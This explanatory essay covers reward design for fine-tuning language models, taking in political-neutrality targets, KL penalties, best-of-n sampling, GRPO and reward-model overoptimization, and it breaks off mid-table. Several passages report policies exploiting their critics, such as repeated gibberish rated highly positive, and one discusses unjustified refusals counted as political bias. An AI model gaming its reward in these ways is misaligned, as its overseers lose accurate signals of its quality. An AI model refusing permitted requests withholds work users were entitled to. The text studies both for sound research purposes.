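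A refusal is hard to score because it can be slanted even though it has no political content. In 2023, users found that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Donald Trump. A critic given only the refusal might score it as neutral. OpenAI now counts declining a political request without a valid reason as one of its five forms of bias. Labels made for social media don't help with this problem. Fewer than 1% of the tweets in the 2016 dataset showed that their author was neutral, so Mohammad and colleagues merged "neutral" with "no clue". That makes sense for tweets, but a critic trained on those labels would put a balanced political essay in the same class as text with no political content, such as a recipe.

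Scores near the center of a political quiz can be misleading, even when a model gets them repeatedly. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) hypothesizes that the smallest language models often get such scores because their answers barely depend on the questions' content.

### Rival targets

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no system can be fully neutral, but that neutrality comes in degrees and is worth approximating. A trainer still needs a target, and people have proposed quite different ones. Two questions help to compare them. *Should the country tax carbon emissions?* depends partly on values, such as how much to spend now to protect people later. *Are human emissions warming the climate?* is a question of fact, and the evidence strongly favors yes.

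One target is for the model to state no political opinion of its own. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, and that Anthropic has trained it with the aim that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. OpenAI also counts it as bias when a model presents political opinions as its own. On the carbon tax, this target rules out *I'd vote for it* but not giving four arguments for the tax and one against, so OpenAI scores lopsided coverage separately. On warming, the target works only if everyone agrees that *yes* is a fact and not an opinion. A model that treated it as an opinion would have to say that people disagree, which is true but misleading. Anthropic avoids this by also asking for factual accuracy on every topic.

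A second proposal, which Anthropic uses in its tests, is equal treatment of opposite requests. If one user asks for an essay in favor of a carbon tax and another asks for one against it, both should get the same depth, engagement and strength of evidence. This catches slants that no single answer reveals, like the one in the Biden and Trump poems, and leaves users free to ask for one-sided material. But each score depends on a pair of answers, so the critic needs a well-matched opposite for every prompt. Equal treatment is also harder to apply to global warming, because an essay denying it can't have evidence as strong as the opposite essay's unless the model invents some or holds back on the other side. Anthropic says Claude should make the best case for "most viewpoints", which allows exceptions without specifying them.

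The model could instead match the views of a population. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes a tool that compares models' answers with opinion polls. Shibani Santurkar, who led that work, says that models often express the dominant view of certain groups and should be more closely aligned with human opinion. If 60% of a country supported a carbon tax, a model that matched the country would favor the tax in six conversations out of ten, and each user would hear only one side. If a quarter of the country doubted human-caused warming, a quarter of users would get a wrong answer. The model could avoid both problems by reporting the poll, but then the poll would be part of the answer and not a target for the model's own stance. Somebody would also have to choose which country to match. Stray and colleagues object that nobody has shown why the spread of public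 opinion should count as neutral.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) rejects the seemingly simpler approach of rewarding answers that leave the reader's opinion unchanged, because people sometimes ought to change their minds. A model trained this way would learn to hide the best arguments, or even to lie, whenever the truth might persuade someone.

### Maximum equal approval

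Stray proposes asking people on each side of a controversial question which answers they approve of. The best answer is the one that as many people as possible on each side approve of, with equal approval on both sides. Stray and colleagues choose it in two steps. They first discard any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, and from these they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. The numbers below are invented.

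| Answer about a carbon tax | Approval from supporters | Approval from opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the tax | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Argues against the tax | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Gives a paragraph to each side | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Declines to answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The refusal has the smallest gap, but the first step eliminates it because both sides prefer the two-paragraph answer, which then wins among the remaining three. Equal treatment alone would not have excluded a model that refused everyone.

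The procedure can make odd choices when there are few answers to choose from. Suppose one answer gets 0.72 from supporters and 0.62 from opponents, and another gets 0.60 and 0.63. The procedure picks the second because its gap is smaller, even though supporters' approval is 0.12 lower and opponents' is only 0.01 higher. Choosing the answer with the highest approval from its less satisfied side would favor the first. With enough small variations in wording, some answer on the frontier should get almost equal approval from both sides, and then both rules pick the same answer. In the study, they mostly did so anyway.

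The researchers in that study took 200 Reddit questions on 20 disputed US issues, some neutral and some heated, and collected eight AI answers to each. The 7,434 participants gave their own position on an issue and then rated an answer without knowing which model had written it. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave an average of about 0.75 to answers arguing their own side and a little under 0.5 to answers arguing the other. Answers with a short paragraph for each side got 0.68 from the more conservative side and 0.69 from the more liberal one, and came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues.

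On average, balance reduces approval less than one might expect. The largest drop was on abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26% lower for balanced answers than for answers that took their side. Some people don't want the other view included. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

The study covered only questions about values, so it doesn't settle the warming question. Suppose an accurate answer gets 0.90 from people who accept the evidence and 0.20 from people who don't, while a vague one gets 0.55 and 0.50. Both answers are on the frontier, and the vague one wins easily. Stray and colleagues expect better results in practice, because people object to misleading arguments and would rate them lower. They also argue that disputes about facts are often disputes about which sources to trust. They say this needs testing. Stray's earlier research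 proposal, *Politically Neutral AI* (2025), lists telling the truth as a separate goal, alongside being trusted by all sides. A trainer could apply the goals in that order by discarding inaccurate answers and then comparing approval among the rest, though somebody would have to judge accuracy.

Scoring stance also requires deciding who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest deciding this by how many people hold a view, not by the strength of its arguments. If an answer has room for three positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least a third of the population should get one. The definition of neutrality in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which borrows from Wikipedia's policy, is stricter about small groups. It means presenting views in proportion and not exaggerating fringe ones. Equal approval, by contrast, gives each included side the same say, even if one has 20% of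 the population and the other 80%. Stray and colleagues defend this as protection for minorities. Critics of formal equality object that treating unequal sides alike can preserve the power of the stronger one. The researchers reply that people often disagree about which side is stronger.

No trainer can survey both sides about every answer a policy generates, so a reward based on approval would need a critic that predicts each side's ratings. Stray and colleagues suggest building simulated survey respondents and checking them against the ratings the researchers have published.

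### Rewards that rise and rewards that peak

A developer who wants less toxicity can usually reward every further drop in the toxicity score. But political neutrality lies in the middle of the stance scale, so the reward has to be highest there and fall on both sides.

Suppose a judge scores answers about the carbon tax from 1 (strongly left) to 5 (strongly right), with 3 for balance. The model being fine-tuned leans left, and the developer wants to correct this. A rising reward equals the score. A peaked reward equals 2 minus the score's distance from 3.

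| Judge's score | Rising reward | Peaked reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

Early in training, the policy might write three answers that score 1, 2 and 3. Once the average is subtracted, the peaked and rising rewards both give −1, 0 and +1, so the updates are identical and the policy moves toward balance. Later it might write answers that score 3, 4 and 5. The peaked reward now gives +1, 0 and −1, which keeps the policy near the middle. The rising reward gives −1, 0 and +1, which makes the balanced answer less likely and the most right-wing one more likely. A developer who looked only at the early results would see no difference between the two rewards.

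The peaked reward has to be calculated for each answer before any averaging. A policy that writes strongly left-wing answers half the time and strongly right-wing ones the other half has an average stance score of 3, but each of its answers earns a reward of 0. If the trainer averaged the stance scores first, the policy would earn the full reward of 2 without ever writing a balanced answer.

A peaked reward also depends more on the judge's calibration, because the definition of a 3 determines where the trained model ends up. If a judge scores every answer one point too low, a rising reward is unaffected, because subtracting the average removes the error. With a peaked reward, an answer that should score 4 scores 3 and earns the most, so the policy settles to the right of center. A judge that scores answers too high would shift the policy to the left.

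In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) multiply a peaked reward of this kind by a helpfulness score, so that empty hedging receives little reward.

### Two scores instead of one

A single left-right score doesn't distinguish a text that makes a good case for each side of the carbon tax debate from one that says only that carbon taxes are a complex issue on which people hold many views. Both get a 3. A judge can tell them apart by scoring the argument for each side separately, for example from 0 to 5.

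| Answer | Liberal argument | Conservative argument | Difference | Smaller score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues only for the tax | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Develops both cases | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Calls the issue complex and stops | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference is zero for both of the last two answers, so a reward that peaks at zero difference is the same for both. The smaller of the two scores is 4 for the full answer and 0 for the empty one. If this smaller score is the reward, the policy can increase it only by improving whichever case is weaker.

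Gaebler and colleagues score liberal and conservative argument separately for this reason. They also want each rubric item to be monotonic, meaning that a higher score always indicates more of the same behavior. A left-right scale is a poor measure of balance, since going from 1 to 3 adds balance and going from 3 to 5 removes it. Separate scores each run in a single direction, and the trainer decides afterward how to combine them.

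Adding the two sides' scores gives 6 both to an answer with 3 for each side and to one with 5 for one side and 1 for the other. Using the smaller score instead favors the balanced answer, but on the warming question it would reward the model for arguing against the evidence. A trainer could use the smaller score for the carbon tax and reward accuracy for warming. But many real prompts ask about both at once, such as whether a carbon tax is worth it given how fast the climate is warming. The judge would then have to score the facts for accuracy and the policy arguments for balance within the same answer.

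## How the reward changes what the model writes

Fine-tuning on a score changes how likely a model is to write each possible text. The change in a text's probability depends on its score, its probability before training, and how heavily training penalizes departures from the original model. For a model with only a few possible outputs, these changes are easy to calculate by hand.

### The penalized reward

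When trainers subtract a KL penalty from the critic's score, each text earns

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the critic's score, π is the probability of the text under the policy, ρ is its probability under the reference model, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy writes a text as often as the reference model does, the logarithm is zero and the score is unchanged. If the policy writes it 20 times as often, the logarithm is 3.0, so at β = 0.5 the score drops by 1.5 points. If the policy writes it less often than the reference model does, the score rises. Averaged over everything the policy writes, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence.

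The policy with the highest average R has a simple form:

π is proportional to ρ · exp(r/β)

The formula multiplies each text's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this with calculus and describes the result as the original model "exponentially tilted" by the reward. An example explains the formula without calculus. Suppose joyful texts had a higher penalized reward than gloomy ones. Moving a little probability from gloomy to joyful texts would then raise the average. But the penalty on joyful texts grows as they become more common, so moving more probability stops helping once both kinds have the same penalized reward. Under the best policy, therefore, every text has the same R, and solving for π gives the formula.

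A hypothetical model continues a story gloomily 50% of the time, calmly 49% of the time and joyfully 1% of the time. The critic gives these continuations rewards of 0, 1 and 4, respectively.

| Continuation | Reward | Reference model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy | 0 | 50% | 36% | 21% | 1% |
| Calm | 1 | 49% | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| Joyful | 4 | 1% | 5% | 23% | 88% |
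| Average reward | | 0.53 | 0.80 | 1.48 | 3.62 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 3.72 |

At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.7 and 55. Multiplying the original probabilities by them gives 0.50, 1.33 and 0.55, and dividing by the total of 2.38 gives joyful text a new probability of 23%. Joyful text is now 23 times as common as before, so its penalty is 3.1 and its penalized reward is 0.87. The other two kinds of text have the same penalized reward.

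Halving β squares every multiplier, so the multiplier for joyful text rises from 55 to almost 3,000. As β falls and the penalty weakens, the share of calm text first rises and then falls. A strong penalty mostly shifts the model from gloomy text to calm text, which is close to how it already wrote, while a weak one shifts it from both to whatever scores highest. A trainer who wanted a slightly warmer model but set β too low would get one that is joyful nearly all the time.

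The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, because only the ratio r/β matters. A toxicity score between 0 and 1 with β = 0.1 has the same effect as a score between 0 and 10 with β = 1. If the reward is a classifier's log odds and β is 1, the multiplier is the odds. A text that the classifier rates 90% likely to be positive gets a multiplier of 9, and one rated 99.9% likely gets 999.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if the reference model gives a text no probability, the penalized policy can't give it any either, because the reward only multiplies the reference model's probability. Very rare texts have nearly the same problem. If joyful continuations had started at one in a million, then at β = 1 they would still make up only about one in 34,000 after training.

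The formula describes the best policy but isn't a practical way to build it, because the rescaling step requires a sum over every possible text. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^113 possible continuations of 24 tokens. Trainers instead draw samples and make many small updates, and the methods below differ mainly in how they do this.

### The 2019 sentiment experiment

Ziegler and colleagues were the first to apply this recipe to a large pretrained language model with human judgments of sentiment as the reward. They first trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 further on novels. The model was given an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote the next 24.

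The reward model started as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that produces a single number. The researchers trained it on the labelers' 5,000 choices, then rescaled its scores so that those for the untuned model's continuations had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each batch of samples can change the policy. PPO also uses a value function, which predicts the final reward from unfinished text.

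Runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. The sentiment experiments therefore used a fixed target of 10 nats and let β vary. At each step, the program raised β by up to 2% if the policy had drifted too far from the reference model, and lowered it by up to 2% if the policy was too close. β can therefore double in 35 steps.

The researchers tested the trained policy on 1,024 new excerpts, with three labelers voting on the continuations of each. The labelers preferred the trained policy's continuations to the untuned model's 88% of the time. In one excerpt, three characters walk up to the counter at a police station. The untuned model had the constable ask, "Hello, can I help you?" In a continuation by the trained policy, he "waved them in, his eyes twinkling as he listened to their tales".

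Samples from the policy trained on the Amazon classifier suggest why labelers liked it less. It often continued passages from novels with phrases that sound like a product review. For example, it continued one tense scene with "I love this. I love this whole room." The policy trained on human choices continued the same scene with two characters smiling at each other.

A policy trained on 20,000 labels beat one trained on 5,000 only 52% of the time, so the extra labels barely helped. Collecting new labels on the policy's own writing during training made no difference. This was a short task with a simple goal, though, and summarization did require labels collected during training.

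The experiment also tested how close training gets to the best policy given by the formula. Because the reward was the Amazon classifier, the researchers could score as many texts as they liked. They estimated the reward that the best policy would earn by drawing a large number of continuations from the untuned model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After two million training samples, their policies still earned much less than this estimate, although longer training closed most of the gap. The comparison was possible only at fairly small divergences from the untuned model, because at larger ones the best policy produces texts that the untuned model very rarely generates.

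Without the penalty, the policy began every continuation with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly", whatever the story was about. The classifier rated this gibberish 99.97% positive on average. Adding a bonus for varied output made the text slightly more varied, but it was still gibberish.

### Rewards for sentences and phrases

Giving every token in a text the same score slows learning, especially for long texts. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) instead scored the text after every sentence.

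Suppose the policy writes three sentences, and the toxicity score of the text so far is 0.05 after the first, 0.60 after the second and 0.55 after the third. The usual reward is 1 minus the final score, or 0.45, and the policy receives it only when the text is complete. Wu and colleagues instead reward each sentence by the amount it lowers the toxicity score. The rewards here are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.05, so nearly all of the penalty falls on the second sentence.

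These three rewards add up to −0.55, the usual reward minus 1. The total is 1 less than the usual reward for every text, so the two methods rank all texts identically and, for a given β, have the same best policy. Sentence rewards only help training reach that policy sooner.

In one experiment, giving a reward for each sentence reduced toxicity more than giving one for the whole text, and it kept the text more fluent. GPT-2 was trained to continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with rewards based on Perspective's toxicity scores. The score for each prompt was that of the most toxic of four continuations. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward per text and 0.081 with one per sentence. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under another language model, was 9.6 before training, 11.8 with one reward per text and 9.8 with one per sentence.

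Perspective supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so some of the improvement may come from texts that exploit its errors. The method also needs a critic that can score unfinished text, and it queries that critic once per sentence instead of once per text. The extra queries take little compute with a small classifier but a lot with a large judge.

Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic*, used a language model to pick out individual phrases. In their example, a movie review praises the "breathtaking visuals" but complains that the story "falls flat". A classifier gives the whole review −2. The language model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, lists the positive and negative phrases. Each token in a positive phrase gets +1 and each token in a negative phrase gets −1. The trainer multiplies these token rewards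 by 0.2 and adds the −2 at the end.

Given prompts that normally lead to negative text, GPT-2 trained this way wrote positive continuations 59% of the time, compared with 54% for PPO using only the score for the whole text. A different classifier from the one used in training measured this, so the gain is less likely to be specific to one classifier. In a detoxification experiment, the average worst-case toxicity was 0.125, compared with 0.179 for PPO. Giving the phrase rewards to random tokens did not help, which suggests that the language model was picking out the words that mattered.

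Running a second language model, the critic, on every sample takes a lot of computation, but Cao and colleagues found that their method still reached lower toxicity than PPO for the same total computation. They did not update the critic during training, and they warn that it may not evaluate the policy's writing well as the policy improves.

Unlike the sentence rewards, these phrase rewards change which policy is best. Ten extra tokens of praise earn 2 points, enough to cancel the −2 for a bad review. A policy could therefore gain reward by adding compliments to a text that stays negative overall. A small weight and the KL penalty both limit this.

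### Steering a frozen model

Another approach leaves the language model's weights unchanged and alters its word choices as it writes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022) call their version CriticControl in *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation*. They had the frozen model write many texts, scored each finished text with a classifier, and trained a value function, the "critic", to predict that score from the text so far.

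As the model writes, the program takes the model's ten most likely next tokens. It multiplies each token's probability by the predicted score with that token added, divided by the predicted score without it. Suppose the text so far is *found a café and had the* and has a predicted 0.6 chance of ending up positive. If adding "best" raises that chance to 0.9, the probability of "best" goes up by half, while the probability of "worst" drops by two thirds if adding it lowers the chance to 0.2.

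This is closely related to the penalized reward. Over a whole text, the intermediate predicted scores cancel out because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, leaving the finished text's chance of being positive divided by the prompt's. If the predictions were perfect and the program adjusted every token, the result would be exactly the best policy for β = 1, with the logarithm of the probability of "positive" as the reward. The probability of a text rated 95% positive would be multiplied by a factor 9.5 times as large as that for a text rated 10%.

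A classifier rated 57% of GPT-2's continuations of movie review openings as positive without steering, 90% with CriticControl, 94% after fine-tuning with PPO, and 99% with both. Human judges saw much less difference. In 200 pairs, they found the steered text more positive in 41% of cases, the untuned text more positive in 36%, and no difference in the rest. They also preferred the untuned model's fluency, 44% to 38%. Kim and colleagues attribute the loss of fluency to forcing positive endings onto negative openings. The classifier's figures are therefore weak evidence that readers would notice the change.

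A developer can turn steering off, or swap in a value function for a different attribute, without retraining the language model. But the program has to evaluate candidate tokens at every step of every answer. Kim and colleagues also name the cost of training the value function with very large models as a limitation. Developers of today's chat models mostly change the weights instead.

### The best of several samples

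The simplest method needs no training. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the critic scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. With the invented story model, best-of-12 returns a joyful continuation if at least one of the 12 samples is joyful, which happens in 11% of runs. It returns a gloomy one only if all 12 are gloomy, which happens in about one run in 4,000.

| Continuation | Reference model | Best of 12 | Best policy with the same KL |
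|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy | 50% | 0.02% | 18% |
| Calm | 49% | 89% | 53% |
| Joyful | 1% | 11% | 28% |
| Average reward | 0.53 | 1.34 | 1.66 |

Both methods move 0.80 nats from the reference model, but best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while the exponential formula also uses their size. If joyful text scored 40 instead of 4, the exponential formula would put nearly all the probability on it, while best-of-12 would still return it 11% of the time. Best-of-n therefore loses useful information when the critic is right about how much better a text is, but it gives some protection when an extreme score is a mistake.

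For years, researchers calculated the KL divergence of best-of-n as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.57 nats for n = 12. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that this formula gives only an upper limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same limit by a different method. In the story example, the true divergence is about half the limit.

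The gap between the formula and the actual divergence can be much larger. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with only two equally likely outputs, such as one that takes each side of a question half the time. With five samples, the side that the critic scores higher is chosen 97% of the time. The divergence stays below 0.7 nats for any n, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and keeps growing. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same output twice in n tries and no two outputs have the same score.

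KL divergence is asymmetric, so measuring it from the reference model to the best-of-n output gives a different figure. In the story example it is 3.5 nats instead of 0.80, because gloomy text was half of the original output and is almost absent from the best-of-n output. *Information Theoretic Guarantees* gives an upper limit of 8.5 nats for n = 12.

The chance that the chosen answer outscores a single new sample from the same model is at most n/(n + 1), or 92% for n = 12, because the new sample is as likely as any of the other 12 to be the best of all 13. Beirami and colleagues cite several comparisons in which best-of-n achieved higher win rates than reinforcement learning at the same divergence. A win rate counts only which answer scores higher, not by how much, so these results don't contradict the table above. Training also usually stops short of the best policy, as it did in 2019.

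Best-of-n remains popular because it is simple, and it serves as a baseline for other methods. However, the model has to write n answers for every request, and the critic has to score them all. The gains from extra samples also shrink quickly. Best-of-n would need about 210 samples per answer to return joyful text 88% of the time, as the best policy does at β = 0.5. It would need at least 60,000 to reach the 10 nats of the 2019 sentiment experiment.

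### Training on the chosen samples

A developer can avoid generating n answers per request by training the model to imitate the chosen ones. Meta did this with Llama 2 in 2023, and Gaebler and colleagues used it in September 2026 to change the political lean of three open models. The sampling and scoring then happen once, during development, and the trained model writes a single answer per request.

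If the story model imitated its best-of-12 outputs perfectly, it would write joyful text 11% of the time. If the developer then repeated the process with the new model, choosing the best of 12 outputs would raise the figure to 76%. Choosing the best of 144 outputs from the original model would give the same figure, but the two rounds use only 24 samples per prompt. Imitation is imperfect in practice, so errors may build up from round to round.

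Gaebler and colleagues ran a single round with a fixed pool of candidate answers for each prompt. Their reward is a weighted sum of rubric scores, so to try new weights they only had to recalculate the sums, choose the new winners and train again. The fixed pool also isolates the effect of the reward, since two trained models differ only in the reward used to select their training texts. But the policy never explores beyond the pool. The researchers say this leaves open what would happen if the policy kept generating new answers under the same reward, including whether it would learn to exploit the judge.

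### GRPO

PPO lets the policy keep generating new answers, but its value function is usually another large neural network that has to fit in memory and learn alongside the policy. Wu and colleagues ran out of memory, so they used a smaller version of GPT-2 as the value function. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training on mathematics, doesn't use a value function.

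For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers. The program subtracts the group's average from each score, as in the example of Marta's train, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers to a prompt get these rubric scores:

| Rubric score | Score minus average | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
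| 1.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 |

The number in the last column determines how much the update raises or lowers the probability of each answer. Standard GRPO applies the same number to every token in an answer, as *Focal Reward* (2026) and *FIPO* (2026) both explain, so it loses the benefit of rewarding individual sentences and phrases.

The program usually makes several updates from one batch of answers, and it limits how much each batch can change the policy. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses a typical recent setup, training a small model with eight answers per prompt. Each batch stops raising the probability of a token in a good answer once the token is 28% more likely than when the policy wrote it, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a bad answer once it is 20% less likely.

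If every answer in a group gets the same score, the update is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that this happens even if all the answers are wrong. Equal scores are a serious problem for rare attributes. If 2% of a model's answers are toxic and the critic gives only a yes or no, 85% of groups of eight will contain no toxic answer and produce no update. A graded score avoids most of these ties because even harmless answers get slightly different scores. *Expert-Guided Rubrics* uses graded scores for this reason and also draws new samples when a group's scores are all equal.

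Dividing by the standard deviation gives small differences in score as much weight as large ones. If the four answers in the table had scored 0.90, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94, the last column would be the same. These differences are twenty times smaller and might be only noise in the judge's scores, yet they push the policy just as strongly. Relative to the differences in score, a fixed β also restrains the policy less in such a group. This matters for attributes like politeness, where a trained model may soon score well on nearly every prompt. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for advanced science and mathematics problems, subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation.

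GRPO usually keeps a KL penalty but applies it as a separate term in the update, outside the reward. In principle the result should be the same, but *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that it is not quite, because the usual code for the term pushes the weights in a slightly different direction from the true penalty. The formula with exp(r/β) is therefore only a rough guide to what a model trained this way will write. The *DeepSeek-V3.2* report (2025) describes a correction.

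GRPO and its variants were among the most popular ways to train language models with reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026, but developers disagree about the penalty. DeepSeek found that the best strength varies by subject, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. *Aryabhata 2* drops it because two copies of the model would not fit on the available hardware. By contrast, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that in small experiments with infrequent rewards, GRPO without a penalty got worse as training went on. Those experiments based the penalty on distance from the policy that had just written the samples instead of from an original reference model, so they show that it helps keep training stable but are weak evidence about whether it preserves the original model's style.

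The case for dropping the penalty is strongest in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and fluent nonsense gets no reward. Sentiment, toxicity and stance have no such check. *Expert-Guided Rubrics*, which covers answers no program can verify, keeps the penalty at β = 0.1.

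## Overshoot and the ways to restrain it

A model can overshoot without any sign of trouble in its training log. Lambert describes a pattern in which the training reward keeps climbing while separate evaluations peak and then decline. This can happen because the model learns to exploit the critic's mistakes, because it produces little besides the highest-scoring content, because it stops producing harmless text that resembles penalized text, or because the reward was wrong from the start. A remedy for one of these problems can be useless against another. A KL penalty, for example, limits how far a model moves but doesn't affect whether it moves in the right direction.

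### Selecting the critic's mistakes

If a critic's score is a text's true quality plus a random error, the top scorer out of a thousand texts is probably good but probably also overrated, because an error in its favor helps a text reach the top. If quality and error both follow bell curves, and the error's variance is a fifth of quality's, true quality rises on average only 83% as much as the score (1 divided by 1.2).

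Random error of this kind makes the score too high, but it never makes the text worse. Quality falls only if the critic's errors grow as the policy moves away from the critic's training data. For example, a critic may learn that longer answers are better because that was true throughout its training data. The policy then writes answers longer than any in that data, and the critic keeps rewarding extra length that readers no longer want.

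Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality rises and falls. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced human judgment with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these comparisons. Finally, they optimized a version of GPT-3 against each proxy, mostly without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

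The gold score first rose and then fell. Its gain over the untuned model depended on the square root of the KL divergence, here called d, and followed a different curve for each method:

Best-of-n: gain = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·ln d)

The constant a reflects how fast quality improves at first, and b reflects how quickly the critic's growing errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the critic and the method. The table uses invented constants: b = 0.2 for both methods, with a = 1 for best-of-n and a = 0.7 for reinforcement learning.

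| KL (nats) | d | Proxy gain, best-of-n | True gain, best-of-n | True gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.12 |
| 9 | 3 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 16 | 4 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 1.69 |
| 25 | 5 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 1.89 |

The best of n draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, and the KL divergence of best-of-n is roughly ln n. The proxy score therefore grows roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence, while the true score falls further behind it.

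In this example, the best-of-n curve peaks at 6.25 nats. The gain falls to zero at four times the peak divergence, whatever the constants. The reinforcement learning curve bends more slowly and peaks at about 148 nats. In the real experiments, too, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the text and to make it worse. A divergence that is much too large for one method can be safe for the other, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods.

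The best-of-n formula was chosen using results with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results with 60,000. The exact form of the other formula is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but that the best-of-n form fits them about equally well.

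Overshoot was smaller with larger critics and with critics trained on more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the critics barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times did not. A larger policy gained less from the training because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

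*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) gives an example from far beyond the peak. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues trained a small policy with reinforcement learning against an even smaller critic. When asked for a company that gives back to its community, the policy eventually wrote that companies should "ensure quality and quality and quality", and continued in the same way. The critic scored this answer at 7.1, and the gold model scored it at −0.9.

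Best-of-n sampling produces mistakes that are easier to read. Gao and colleagues asked their model "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and recorded the highest-scoring answer as they increased the number of samples.

| Samples | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
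| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy model scored an answer about a tornado above the correct one. The gold model was also wrong, scoring an answer about a pothole above the correct one. These experiments measure how far a small reward model departs from a large one, not how far either departs from what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation.

### Stopping sooner

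A KL penalty is the standard protection against overshoot, but in these experiments it only had the effect of stopping early. The policy settled at a smaller divergence with the penalty than without it. At any given divergence, however, the penalty did not improve the gold score, and it made the proxy score more inflated. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

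Real projects have no gold model, so a trainer who wants to stop at the peak has to find it another way. The trainer can pause now and then and have people compare new samples with old ones, or score the samples with a second critic, which works only if its errors differ from the first one's. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, judged their trained policies with both a large reward model trained on the same preferences as the critics and a general language model that had never seen those preferences. The general model detected more overshoot.

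The amount of preference data also limits how far training can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a simple rule for this. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence in nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

A policy that diverges from its starting model by K nats can, in effect, pick the best of e^K texts. But M comparisons cover at most 2M texts, and the critic has no information about the rest. Once K exceeds ln M, further divergence only gives the policy more room to exploit the critic's errors. Aouad and colleagues tested this rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, critics of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

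Because of the logarithm, restraining overshoot with more data takes a lot of it. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the possible gain by only 41%. For the 5,000 labels of the 2019 sentiment experiment, ln M is 8.5, close to the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed. This is a rough check at best, because the full formula includes a factor for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another, which is hard to estimate for real text.

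### Several critics at once

If critics make different mistakes, a trainer can combine their scores so that the model isn't rewarded for exploiting any single mistake. Suppose five critics score two answers. The first gets 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, because the fifth critic overrates it. The second gets 2.5 from all five.

| Rule for combining scores | First answer | Second answer |
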